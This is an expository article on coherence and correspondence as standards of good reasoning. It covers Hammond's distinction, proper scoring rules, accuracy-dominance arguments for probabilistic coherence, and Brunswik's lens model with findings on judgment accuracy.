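# Coherence and correspondence as standards of good reasoning

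## What the two standards measure

Coherence and correspondence are two standards for judging the reasoning of a person or any other system that forms judgments. Coherence is how well the judgments fit with one another. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of no rain at 40% fails this standard whatever the weather turns out to be. Correspondence is how well the judgments fit the world, which in this case means how close the forecast came to the actual weather. The names come from philosophy, but the debate over which standard matters more belongs mostly to psychology, where it bears on whether people are generally good or bad at reasoning.

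Kenneth Hammond (1917–2015), a psychologist at the University of Colorado, brought the two standards into the study of judgment and decision making. He worked on both laboratory research and public policy. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes how he helped Denver settle a dispute over which bullet its police should carry. His 1996 book *Human Judgment and Social Policy* was the fullest early treatment of the distinction. According to the table of contents printed in the Brunswik Society's newsletter (1995) while the book was in press, one chapter covers the tension between two "theories of competence" in engineering, medicine, economics and science.

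In a passage quoted in *Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009), Hammond wrote that correspondence researchers study "the empirical accuracy of judgments", whether or not anyone can justify or even describe the thinking behind them. Coherence researchers, he wrote, check whether a person's thinking is internally consistent "irrespective of whether the judgment is empirically accurate", and sometimes no test of accuracy exists. *The uses and abuses of the coherence-correspondence distinction* (Polonioli, 2015) collects shorter definitions from Hammond's 2007 book *Beyond Rationality*. Coherence is "the consistency of the elements of the person's judgment", or more loosely "make it all fit together". Correspondence is the match between a judgment and "the empirical fact that is the object of the judgment".

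### The rules of coherence

Hammond knew that "fit together" is vague. In practice, researchers check people's answers against rules from logic, probability theory and the theory of choice. Four of these rules come up often.

The most basic are the probability axioms. The philosopher James M. Joyce states them as conditions on a person's degrees of confidence. Confidence in a logical truth must exceed confidence in a contradiction, and every other degree of confidence must lie between those two or at one of them. Confidence must also add up properly: for any claims X and Y,

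P(X or Y) + P(X and Y) = P(X) + P(Y).

Coherent probabilities are 0 for contradictions and 1 for logical truths, and they satisfy P(X) + P(Y) = P(X or Y) + P(X and Y). If Y is not-X, the right side equals 1, because "X or not-X" is certain and "X and not-X" is impossible. P(X) and P(not-X) must therefore sum to 1. A forecaster who gives X a 70% chance and not-X a 40% chance is incoherent, because the two sum to 110%.

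The conjunction rule, which follows from the axioms of probability, is that P(A and B) can never be larger than P(A). Rain with thunder cannot be likelier than rain, because every case of rain with thunder is also a case of rain. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people broke this rule on certain cleverly chosen problems. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig point out in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016) that Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder had already used the rule to test children's reasoning, and had reported that most children obey it from about age eight.

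Bayes' rule ties a person's opinion after seeing evidence to the opinions he or she held before:

P(A|B) = P(A) × P(B|A) / P(B),

where P(A|B) is the probability of A given B. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes out positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. Someone who accepts these figures and then gets a positive result should put the chance of disease at about 7.5%. To answer 80% is to ignore the base rate, which is the 1% one started from.

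Transitivity governs choices instead of beliefs. Whoever prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa must also prefer tea to cocoa.

Arkes and colleagues list many other coherence rules, including one that a choice should not change when someone rewords the options without changing their meaning. They call all such rules "syntactical" because one can check them without knowing anything about the subject, whether it is diseases, weather or tea. This is very convenient for experimenters, who can mark an answer wrong immediately.

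Repeat consistency, meaning giving the same answer to the same case on different days, is distinct from both coherence and correspondence. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, treat it as a "silver standard", to use when neither the probability axioms nor the true answer is available. Consistent answers can still be incoherent, as when a doctor gives the same incoherent pair of probabilities every day.

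### Accuracy and how to score it

The accuracy of an estimate of a quantity, such as the height of a tower, is how close it is to the true value. Accuracy is harder to judge for probabilities, because a forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain is not simply wrong if the day stays dry.

The usual measure of correspondence for probability judgments is the Brier score. Each judgment scores (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. These scores are summed or averaged over many judgments, and lower is better. An 80% forecast of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time.

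The squaring does real work. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is q, the score he or she should expect from announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the probability p that the forecaster announces, and it is zero when p equals q, the probability the forecaster actually holds. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting q. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest reporting a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between p and the outcome o is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a lower penalty from announcing 100%.

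Psychologists often measure calibration too. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) explains it as a match between a person's average confidence and the share of their opinions that are true. People who are 80% sure of a set of claims are overconfident by this measure if only 60% of the claims are true. Calibration is only one part of accuracy, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and averages a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would get close to the perfect score of zero.

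### Coherent and wrong, incoherent and nearly right

The psychologist Jonathan Baron gives a simple example of coherence without accuracy. Someone says that a coin will land heads with probability 0.9 and tails with probability 0.1. The two probabilities are coherent because they sum to 1. But if the coin is fair, they are inaccurate, and the expected Brier score for heads is 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 for a person who says 0.5.

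Arkes and colleagues compare two hypothetical people's beliefs about HIV. The first is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. These probabilities sum to 100%, so they are coherent, but the belief is wrong. Thabo Mbeki's government in South Africa held a similar view and failed to set up a timely programme of antiretroviral treatment. By one estimate, the delay led to about 330,000 deaths. The second person is 99.9% sure that HIV causes AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does not. These probabilities sum to 100.9%, so they are incoherent, but this person would have provided the drugs.

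The Brier score measures the difference. Summed over the two statements, the coherent denier scores about 1.96, nearly the worst possible, and the incoherent believer about 0.0001. The believer's incoherence is tiny and the denier's error is huge, so the example shows that the two standards can rank people differently, but not how often they do. The believer could restore coherence and lower the score slightly by cutting the 1% probability to 0.1%.

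Perfect correspondence guarantees coherence. A person who gave probability 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood would obey the probability axioms, since exactly one of A and not-A is true. The reverse does not hold, because the axioms do not determine whether A or not-A is true.

### How Hammond sorted the field

Hammond used the distinction to explain why psychologists studying judgment had come to such different opinions of it. As Dhami and Mumpower describe the scheme, he placed Ward Edwards, who compared people with Bayes' rule, on the coherence side, along with the later "heuristics and biases" programme of Kahneman and Tversky. A heuristic is a simple decision rule that ignores part of the available information, and the programme became famous for showing where such rules lead people to break the laws of probability. Hammond placed his own school, social judgment theory, on the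 correspondence side with his teacher Egon Brunswik, who studied how creatures use cues to perceive things they cannot observe directly. Cues are observable signs that are imperfect guides to those things, and Brunswik's "lens model" is a diagram of this process. Hammond argued that people tend to look incompetent when measured against coherence but tend to look well adapted when measured against correspondence.

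Research on base rates fits the pattern. In 1973 Kahneman and Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer or a lawyer. Changing the stated proportion of engineers in the group barely changed their answers, though Bayes' rule requires the answers to change with it. In 2005 Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan had subjects predict which of two events would come next. Subjects got a point for each correct prediction and learned the base rates over 200 trials with feedback. They later followed the base rate 37% of the time if it had kept shifting while the other cue was stable, and 56% of the time if the base rate had been the stable source. In a further experiment, one source was made more rewarding to follow than the other, and subjects shifted towards it. Evidently, people who neglect base rates in written problems can use them when doing so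 helps.

The comparison is imperfect because the later experiments changed the task as well as the standard. Participants learned from hundreds of trials instead of reading a paragraph. The distinction between coherence and correspondence also classifies tests better than schools of research, since each school uses both kinds of test. The heuristics-and-biases programme has long studied calibration, which concerns accuracy, and Brunswik's followers routinely measure whether people judge the same case the same way twice.

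### How the words widened

In philosophy, coherence and correspondence are rival theories of what truth is. Dawson and Gregory (2009), in *Correspondence and coherence in science*, trace correspondence back to Plato and Aristotle, for whom a true statement reflects reality. The coherence theory grew out of the work of Immanuel Kant at the end of the eighteenth century. Kant's disciple Jakob Fries argued that humans cannot get outside themselves to compare their ideas with the objects, so the best they can hope for is a coherent view of nature. Hammond borrowed the names but did not treat the two as rivals. A psychologist can test people on the conjunction rule without believing that truth consists in coherence, and the same judgment can pass or fail on either standard.

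Coherence in the philosophers' sense can also mean agreement with what other people already believe. Dawson and Gregory give the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who joined a Vienna maternity hospital in 1846. On the ward that trained medical students, who came from the autopsy room, 9.9% of mothers died each year, compared with 3.3% on the ward that trained midwives. Semmelweis had staff wash their hands in chlorinated lime water, and deaths from childbed fever fell to just over 1%. Many physicians still dismissed the result. Without a theory of bacteria, they had no coherent account of why washing should work. Semmelweis's beliefs may have been consistent with one another, but they did not fit the medicine of the day.

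Psychologists similarly stretched the meaning of coherence. Polonioli shows that Hammond had used the word for the fit among a person's own judgments, but later writers defined it as agreement with a formal model such as Bayes' rule. Someone who accepts that 30% of a group are engineers, then answers as though 70% were, has made judgments that conflict with each other. But if the experimenter supplied the 30% and the subject never took it in, the answer conflicts with the experimenter's figure rather than with the subject's own judgments. Some writers went further and counted as incoherent any strategy that doesn't let a strength on one attribute make up for a weakness on another. Polonioli rightly objects that a person who never makes such trades may be consistent.

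The meaning of correspondence widened even more. For Hammond it meant accuracy, which he supposed natural selection rewards. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, wrote instead of "multiple correspondence criteria", which Polonioli says include speed, economy with information, reproductive fitness and successful dealings with others. Arkes and colleagues add health, wealth and a happy marriage. Success by these measures is different from accuracy. A walker who takes every stick for a snake is usually wrong but seldom bitten, and a gambler who knows the exact odds of every horse wins nothing if he never bets.

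Dunwoody and Polonioli have each proposed a way to tidy this up. Dunwoody would keep Hammond's pair but split coherence into consistency within one person and agreement with norms that others hold. He would also add a third class of test, pragmatism, for whether a judgment serves the goals of the person making it. Like coherence and correspondence, pragmatism is also the name of a theory of truth. That theory, associated with William James, holds that the truth of a statement consists in the usefulness of accepting it. Polonioli would drop Hammond's terms and ask whether someone is following the relevant rule ("rule-based rationality") and whether they are achieving a goal ("goal-based rationality"). He concedes that his scheme leaves out virtues such as open-mindedness, and that psychologists do not agree on what a goal is.

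Polonioli's terms describe the dispute between the schools well, but they treat accuracy as one goal among many, on a par with money. Whether incoherent people are less accurate and whether they end up poorer are separate questions that need separate evidence, and Dunwoody's third class keeps them separate. Most studies that measure coherence have also kept to a narrow meaning of the term. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the degree to which someone's probabilities conform to the axioms of probability.

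From here on, coherence means the fit of judgments or choices with one another, and "probabilistic coherence" means conformity to the probability axioms. Correspondence means fit with the world. Its two kinds are accuracy, which is closeness to the fact a judgment is about, and success, which is attaining a goal such as wealth, health, reproduction or reward. In the HIV example, the denier's Brier score of 1.96 shows a lack of accuracy, and the 330,000 deaths show a lack of success.

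## The case for coherence: incoherent beliefs are less accurate than they could be

The incoherent believer in the HIV example could improve their Brier score by becoming coherent, but only because HIV causes AIDS. If it did not, the same change would worsen the score. The strongest argument that coherence serves accuracy relies on a different kind of change. For every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are.

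Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, showed this for the Brier score in work published in 1974. Dennis Lindley extended the idea to a broad class of scores in 1982, but he had to put the forecasts through a mathematical transformation before comparing them with the rules of probability, which made the result hard to interpret. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, removed the transformation. Their theorem has two halves:

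- If a forecast is incoherent, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty in every possible outcome.
- If a forecast is coherent, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

Philosophers say one forecast "accuracy-dominates" another when it scores better in every outcome. Every incoherent forecast is accuracy-dominated by some other forecast, and no coherent forecast is.

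In 1998, James Joyce turned the mathematics into an argument about rationality. If one set of beliefs is further from the truth than another in every possible world, a person can find that out without any evidence about which world is the real one. Joyce concluded that holding the worse set is irrational, regardless of any practical harm. He later conceded in *Accuracy and Coherence* that some of his original assumptions about how to measure accuracy were poorly justified and stronger than he needed. He also stressed that the accuracy score is a tool for someone else to judge a person's beliefs, and that people do not pick their beliefs to get a good score, if they choose them at all.

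### A worked example

Suppose someone gives a claim A a probability of 0.7 and gives not-A a probability of 0.5. These sum to 1.2, so they are incoherent. If A is true, the summed Brier score is

(1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34,

and if A is false it is

(0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.5)² = 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74.

Subtracting 0.1 from each probability leaves 0.6 and 0.4. The score becomes 0.32 if A is true and 0.72 if A is false. It improves by 0.02 either way, without the person learning anything about A.

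A graph shows why. Its horizontal axis is the probability of A, and its vertical axis is the probability of not-A. The person's judgments are the point (0.7, 0.5). The point (1, 0) represents A being true, and (0, 1) represents A being false. Coherent pairs of probabilities sum to 1, so they all lie on the straight line between those two points. The Brier score is the squared distance from the person's point to the end of the line that matches the truth.

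The shortest way from (0.7, 0.5) to the line is to go straight at it, at a right angle, and this leads to (0.6, 0.4). The old point, the new point and either end of the line then form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras

(old point to truth)² = (old point to new point)² + (new point to truth)².

The left side is the old score and the last term is the new score. They differ by the squared distance moved, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. This difference is the same whichever end of the line is the truth.

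The same reasoning works for longer lists of claims. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible combinations of true and false. On a graph with one axis for each claim, these averages fill a shape whose corners are the possible combinations. An incoherent set of probabilities is a point outside the shape, and the nearest point in the shape is closer to every corner than the incoherent point is.

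Sometimes the gain is larger than the squared distance moved. Predd and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another, although the first cannot happen without the second. Suppose the first is rain with thunder and the second is rain. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both, and the squared distance is 0.08. The gain is exactly 0.08 if there is a thunderstorm or the day stays dry. If it rains without thunder, the gain is 0.48, because the score falls from 1.105 to 0.625.

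Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, state a version of the theorem that includes the size of the gain. They measure the gap between a forecast and a coherent alternative as the extra penalty one should expect for announcing the forecast instead of the alternative, if the alternative gave the true probabilities. For the Brier score, this gap is the squared distance between the two. A forecast's incoherence is its gap from the nearest coherent alternative, and switching to that alternative improves the score by at least this amount in every outcome.

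No other forecast is guaranteed to beat the old one by more than the measured incoherence. If the nearest coherent set gave the true probabilities, it would beat the old forecast by exactly that amount on average, and because the score is proper, no other forecast would do better on average. A forecast that beat the old one by more than that amount in every outcome would also do so on average, so no such forecast can exist. The 0.02 in the example is therefore the largest improvement that anyone can guarantee without knowing whether A is true.

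### The choice of score

The proof by Predd and colleagues requires a proper scoring rule. The rule must also be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a probability never makes the score jump, and it must score each claim separately and add up the results over a finite list of claims. The Brier score meets these conditions, as does the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

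The best repair depends slightly on which score is used. Under the logarithmic score, someone who starts with 0.7 and 0.5 should move to about 0.604 and 0.396, and gains about 0.043 whether or not A is true. A person who wants a guaranteed gain must therefore choose a score first.

Mathematicians have since loosened the conditions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, covers scores that are not sums of separate scores for each claim, and replaces continuity with a weaker condition that he proves cannot be weakened further. With infinitely many claims, total penalties can become infinite and impossible to compare. One way Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) deal with this, in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, is to ask whether a rival can beat any finite batch of the forecasts by a fixed margin in every outcome.

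Properness is harder to do without. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between each probability and the truth, instead of its square. The judgments 0.7 for A and 0.5 for not-A then receive a total penalty of 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if A is false. Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 changes neither penalty, and no other coherent pair lowers both. With three possibilities, an incoherent forecast can even do better than a coherent one in every case. If three evenly matched horses race, giving each a one-third chance results in a penalty of 4/3 whichever horse wins. Giving each a zero chance is absurd, since one of them has to win, but it results in a penalty of only 1.

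Some philosophers, including Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich, have defended plain distance as the right measure of accuracy. Joyce replies with the example of a fair die. A probability of one-sixth for each side is clearly reasonable, but under the plain-distance score, a person who holds it should expect to do better by announcing zero for each side. Joyce rejects the score for this reason, arguing that a person should not have to abandon sensible beliefs to count as accurate.

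His reply assumes some of what he wants to prove. To calculate the expected penalty on a claim, one weights the two outcomes by p and 1 − p, which already treats the chances of the claim and its negation as summing to 1. A sceptic about coherence could refuse to weight them this way. But another reason to use a proper score is that any other kind rewards forecasters for misreporting what they think. Anyone who accepts the Brier score for that reason must also accept the theorem.

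### The betting argument

An older argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities expose a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey mentioned this only in passing in "Truth and Probability", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, philosophers still disagree about what he meant to show by it. De Finetti identified a person's degree of belief with the odds at which he or she would bet. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A 0.5 should then regard 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, and 50 cents as fair for one that pays $1 if A is false. Both tickets together cost $1.20, and exactly one of them pays, so the buyer loses 20 cents. If the two probabilities sum to less than 1, a bookmaker can make a sure profit by buying the tickets from the person instead.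 Coherent probabilities never lead to a sure loss of this kind. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, notes that de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a sure loss exactly when some other set has a better Brier score in every outcome. The betting argument also assumes that the person will actually trade at those prices, which may not be true, whereas the accuracy argument applies even to someone who never bets. Money pumps, the matching argument about preferences, depend on the same assumption about trading.

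### Incoherence puts a floor under error

The theorem shows that incoherent people could do better. A simpler argument shows how badly they must be doing already. The truth is itself coherent, because perfectly accurate judgments obey the probability axioms. The same holds if the thing to be judged is an objective chance, such as the bias of a coin, because the chances of heads and tails also sum to 1. Since the truth is one of the coherent sets, the nearest coherent set cannot be further away than the truth is:

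distance to the nearest coherent set ≤ distance to the truth.

So a person's probabilities are always at least as close to coherence as they are to the truth. If the probabilities for A and not-A are both within 0.05 of the true ones, their sum must be within 0.1 of 1. If they sum to 1.2, at least one of them must be off by 0.1 or more, and an observer can know this without knowing anything about A.

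Coherence does not guarantee accuracy, however. The HIV denier was perfectly coherent and still had nearly the worst Brier score possible. Similarly, if two clocks disagree by ten minutes, at least one must be wrong by five minutes or more, but both could be an hour slow even if they agree.

The guaranteed reduction in the score from becoming coherent is usually small. For a claim and its negation, it is half the square of the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. Someone who gives 0.9 to both A and not-A can cut the score substantially, from 0.82 to 0.5, by changing both probabilities to 0.5. But in the worked example the reduction was only 0.02, from a score of 0.34 or 0.74, and for a sum of 1.02 it is only 0.0002. A weather forecaster whose probabilities are slightly inconsistent is therefore better off learning more about the weather than correcting the inconsistency.

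An observer also needs related questions to find the floor. Someone who gives only one probability for rain cannot be incoherent. Hess and Levine point out that the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must sum to the probability of "rainy". A forecaster who gives these three events probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 has made an error somewhere, and the floor is about 0.003. Adding more related questions can raise the floor but never lower it.

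### Which coherent beliefs?

The theorem guarantees a gain in accuracy only to someone who moves to the nearest coherent set of beliefs. A person who starts with 0.7 for A and 0.5 for not-A can become coherent in many ways, most of which would improve accuracy if A turns out one way and reduce it if A turns out the other.

| P(A) | P(not-A) | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
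| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The most natural repair is probably to keep the 0.7 and lower the other probability to 0.3. This improves the score if A is true and worsens it if A is false. The score is certain to improve only if the person's new probability for A is between about 0.588 and 0.608.

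The guaranteed repair is also not always the best choice. In a case that Konek discusses and several philosophers have used, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. He correctly gives heads a probability of 0.2, but he also gives tails 0.2. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, which would lower his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. But it would be silly for Joshua to adopt it, because he knows the coin is biased towards tails. He should move to 0.2 and 0.8. This pair isn't guaranteed to improve his score, which would rise to 1.28 if the coin landed heads and fall to 0.08 if it landed tails. Given the real chances, however, its average score is 0.32.

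Joyce replies that the theorem was never meant as advice. One can say that 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate than Joshua's probabilities without recommending them, just as one can say that Hitler was worse than Franco in every respect without praising Franco. This seems right, but it limits the argument. The existence of a more accurate pair proves that Joshua has gone wrong somewhere, but he has to look at his evidence about the coin to find out which of his two probabilities is the mistake.

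The guaranteed repair can lead to worse choices. In Konek's example, Joshua chooses between two bets. The first pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails. The second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the coin's real chances, the second bet is worth 4.6 on average and the first only 3.8, and anyone who gives heads less than a one-third chance will prefer the second. If Joshua goes by his 0.2 for heads, he chooses the better bet. If he first moves to 0.5 and 0.5, he switches to the worse one, even though his beliefs are now coherent and sure to be more accurate by the Brier score. This result depends on which of his original beliefs he acts on, because if he had gone by his 0.2 for tails, he would have chosen the worse bet from the start.

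### Getting part of the way

The nearest coherent set may also be hard to find. With two claims it takes simple arithmetic, and Collins and colleagues used a computer to find it for people's answers to groups of three related quiz questions. With many claims it can be very hard. Thirty simple claims about an election and the economy can be true or false in more than a billion combinations, and someone with opinions about complicated mixtures of those claims may have to consider all of them. In richer languages, such as arithmetic, full coherence cannot be computed, even in principle. The forum post *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* points out that no computable function gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that reasoners with limited abilities often have to give up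 some coherence to be accurate.

Even if nobody can be fully coherent, becoming less incoherent can improve accuracy, as De Bona and Staffel (2017) show in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*. For suitable scores, including the Brier score, a person who moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set of beliefs gets more accurate with every step, whatever the truth is. Someone who starts with 0.7 in A and 0.5 in not-A and goes only halfway, to 0.65 and 0.45, has a Brier score of 0.325 if A is true and 0.725 if A is false. Both scores are better by 0.015, which is three-quarters of the improvement from becoming fully coherent. The first steps improve accuracy the most, so people who never become fully coherent can still get much of the benefit.

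The guaranteed betting loss also shrinks as the probabilities move toward coherence. If Joshua knew nothing about his coin and raised both of his probabilities from 0.2 to 0.21, his Brier score would fall from 0.68 to about 0.668, and his largest guaranteed loss on a pair of $1 bets would fall from 60 cents to 58.

The result applies only to steps along this path. De Bona and Staffel say that reducing incoherence and increasing accuracy are compatible but not equivalent aims. Someone who gives A 0.2 and not-A 0.85 is much less incoherent than someone who gives them 0.7 and 0.5, because the two numbers add up to 1.05 instead of 1.2. But if A is true, the less incoherent person is less accurate, with a score of 1.36 compared to 0.34. In general, we can say only that the more incoherent person is passing up a larger sure gain in accuracy.

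De Bona and Staffel want to compare people by how incoherent their beliefs are, counting someone closer to coherence as more rational to that extent. Babic objects in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that such comparisons can depend on luck. He proposes a test in which one person starts out less incoherent than another, and both then learn the same thing and revise their beliefs in the same careful way. What they happened to learn should not reverse their ranking.

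His counterexample involves two people, here called Ann and Ben, with opinions about the bias of a coin. Let θ be the coin's chance of landing tails, which can be anything from 0 to 1. A coherent opinion about θ is a curve over that range with an area of 1 under it. Ann's curve is 1/(1 − θ), and the area under it is infinite. Ben's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), with an area of π, or about 3.14. Both opinions are incoherent, but Ann's is far worse, because no rescaling could reduce the area under her curve to 1.

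They toss the coin once, and each updates by multiplying their curve by the chance of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads. If the coin lands tails, the area under Ann's curve is still infinite and Ben's falls to about 1.57, so Ben is still more coherent. If it lands heads, Ann's curve becomes a flat line at height 1. The area under it is exactly 1, so she is now perfectly coherent, while Ben's area is again about 1.57. Which of them counts as more rational therefore depends on how the coin lands, even though neither has reasoned better than the other.

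The weak point is how Ann and Ben update. Ordinary Bayesians finish by rescaling the curve so that its area is 1, and Babic leaves this step out. Without it, even a coherent person who starts with a flat curve of area 1 and sees heads ends up incoherent, with an area of one-half. Babic replies that rescaling would remove the very incoherence that De Bona and Staffel want to measure. He adds that if people do rescale, it matters only whether they can, not how incoherent they were beforehand. This is a reasonable worry about ranking people over time, but it does not affect the guarantee that De Bona and Staffel proved, which concerns one person's beliefs at one moment and holds both before and after the toss. The theorem also covers only finite lists of claims, so it does not apply to Ann, whose curve has infinite area. Babic accepts the betting version of the argument, on which less incoherent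 people are exposed to smaller sure losses.

There is still the problem of how an incoherent person should learn from evidence. De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the standard Bayesian rule is not defined for someone whose starting beliefs are incoherent. They return to betting and extend an argument about sure losses over time to work out what makes a plan for revising beliefs good, whether or not the person starts out coherent.

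## Hammond's view: both standards count, and the task decides

The accuracy argument for coherence compares a person's probabilities with one another and needs no information about the world. Kenneth Hammond started instead with a person trying to judge something uncertain in the world from imperfect evidence, and asked what makes such judgments accurate. He concluded that people need both coherence and correspondence, and that the task determines which way of thinking will work best. He based this view on a model of how people use evidence, which he took from his teacher Egon Brunswik and tested for most of his career.

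### The lens model

In Brunswik's lens model, cues connect a fact that a person cannot observe directly, such as a patient's intelligence, to the person's judgment of it. None of the cues is fully reliable. The person combines them into one judgment, roughly as a lens focuses scattered rays of light to a point. Since any cue may mislead or be missing, people learn to substitute one for another. A doctor, for example, can recognise the same illness in two patients with different symptoms.

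Brunswik measured performance by the correlation between a person's judgments and the facts over many cases, which he called achievement. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together, and 0 means no linear relationship. Achievement is an incomplete measure of accuracy, because a clinician who overestimated every patient's IQ by exactly 20 points would still have an achievement of 1.

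In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues published an equation that splits achievement into parts. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

To use it, a researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the fact, and a second weighted sum that best predicts the person's judgments. The terms, as Dhami and Mumpower define them, are these:

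- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the facts.
- R_e is the predictability of the task, the correlation between the facts and the weighted sum that best predicts them.
- R_s is cognitive control, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It is high if the person applies one set of weights steadily.
- G is knowledge, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the person relies on the cues in roughly the way the facts warrant.
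- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It picks up knowledge that a weighted sum misses, such as a cue that matters only in combination with another. In most studies it is close to zero.

Suppose that C is 0, G is 0.9, R_e is 0.8 and R_s is 0.7. Achievement is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. If the person applied the same knowledge with perfect control, R_s would be 1 and achievement would rise to 0.72. Perfect knowledge with the same control would raise it only to 0.56, so this person would gain more by perfecting control than by perfecting knowledge. Perfecting both would raise achievement to 0.8, the most that a weighted sum of these cues allows.

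Repeat consistency therefore limits accuracy, even though the lens model contains no test of coherence. Hammond distinguished repeat consistency from cognitive control. A person can answer the same case the same way every time by following a rule that no weighted sum describes, but someone whose answers to the same case change from day to day can't be following a weighted sum closely. If the person in the example departs from the weights only through random slips, two rounds of answers to the same cases will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

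A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A clinician who always judges intelligence solely by a useless cue has an R_s of 1, a G of 0 and an achievement of 0. R_s also does not measure probabilistic coherence.

### Clinicians judging intelligence

Hammond first applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955, using data that his student F. J. Todd had collected the year before. Todd asked 10 clinicians to judge the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test and compared the judgments with the patients' scores on an IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47. The best weighted sum of the four most useful Rorschach cues correlated with IQ at 0.479, so the typical clinician did almost as well as the formula.

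When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said about the inkblots, their median achievement rose to 0.64, well above 0.479. R_e limits only what a person can get from a weighted sum of the cues that the researcher measured, so people who notice something else can exceed it.

Some clinicians relied on cues that had no value, and others ignored good ones. The clinicians also could not accurately report the weights they were using. Hammond could still predict their judgments by fitting a weighted sum of the cues to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and applying it to the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and judgment was 0.85.

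The equation can also correct a mistaken reading of achievement scores. In 1963 L. Grebstein compared naive, semi-sophisticated and sophisticated clinicians on a similar task and concluded that experience did not improve performance. Hammond and his colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the groups were equally steady but the more sophisticated clinicians had higher G, meaning that their reliance on the cues more closely matched how well the cues predicted the outcome.

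### How accurate people are

Hundreds of lens model studies have followed. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering nearly 320,000 judgments. Mean achievement was 0.55. The version they published in 2008 has 249 tasks and a mean of 0.56. In the 2007 set, G averaged 0.81, R_s 0.80, R_e 0.79 and C only 0.05. Across tasks, mean achievement correlated more strongly with mean knowledge (G, 0.77) than with R_s (0.52) or R_e (0.40).

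These averages overstate the accuracy of everyday judgment, because most of the tasks gave people a chance to learn over many trials. Mean achievement was 0.60 in those tasks and 0.44 in the rest. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, left out tasks with feedback, on the grounds that doctors and managers seldom find out how accurate they were. Mean achievement in the remaining 49 tasks was 0.39.

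They also give a figure of 0.45, which corrects for unreliability in both the judges' answers and the measures of the facts. This figure is useful for estimating what people know. But a patient receives the doctor's actual judgment, inconsistencies included, so 0.39 is the better estimate of accuracy in practice.

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Four weather forecasters had an achievement of 0.96 for temperature and a little over 0.7 for rain and snow. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their achievement was about zero when their ratings were compared with how long the patients lived. Averages by field ran from 0.22 in psychology to 0.50 in business. Experts did no better than students overall, although few studies gave both groups the same task.

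The task may affect how consistently people think as well as how much they can know. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer found that people become less consistent when a task is less predictable. He suggested that they keep changing their approach because they can never tell from noisy feedback whether the last change helped. Karelaia and Hogarth found this pattern in field studies, where R_e and R_s correlated at 0.52, but not in laboratory studies.

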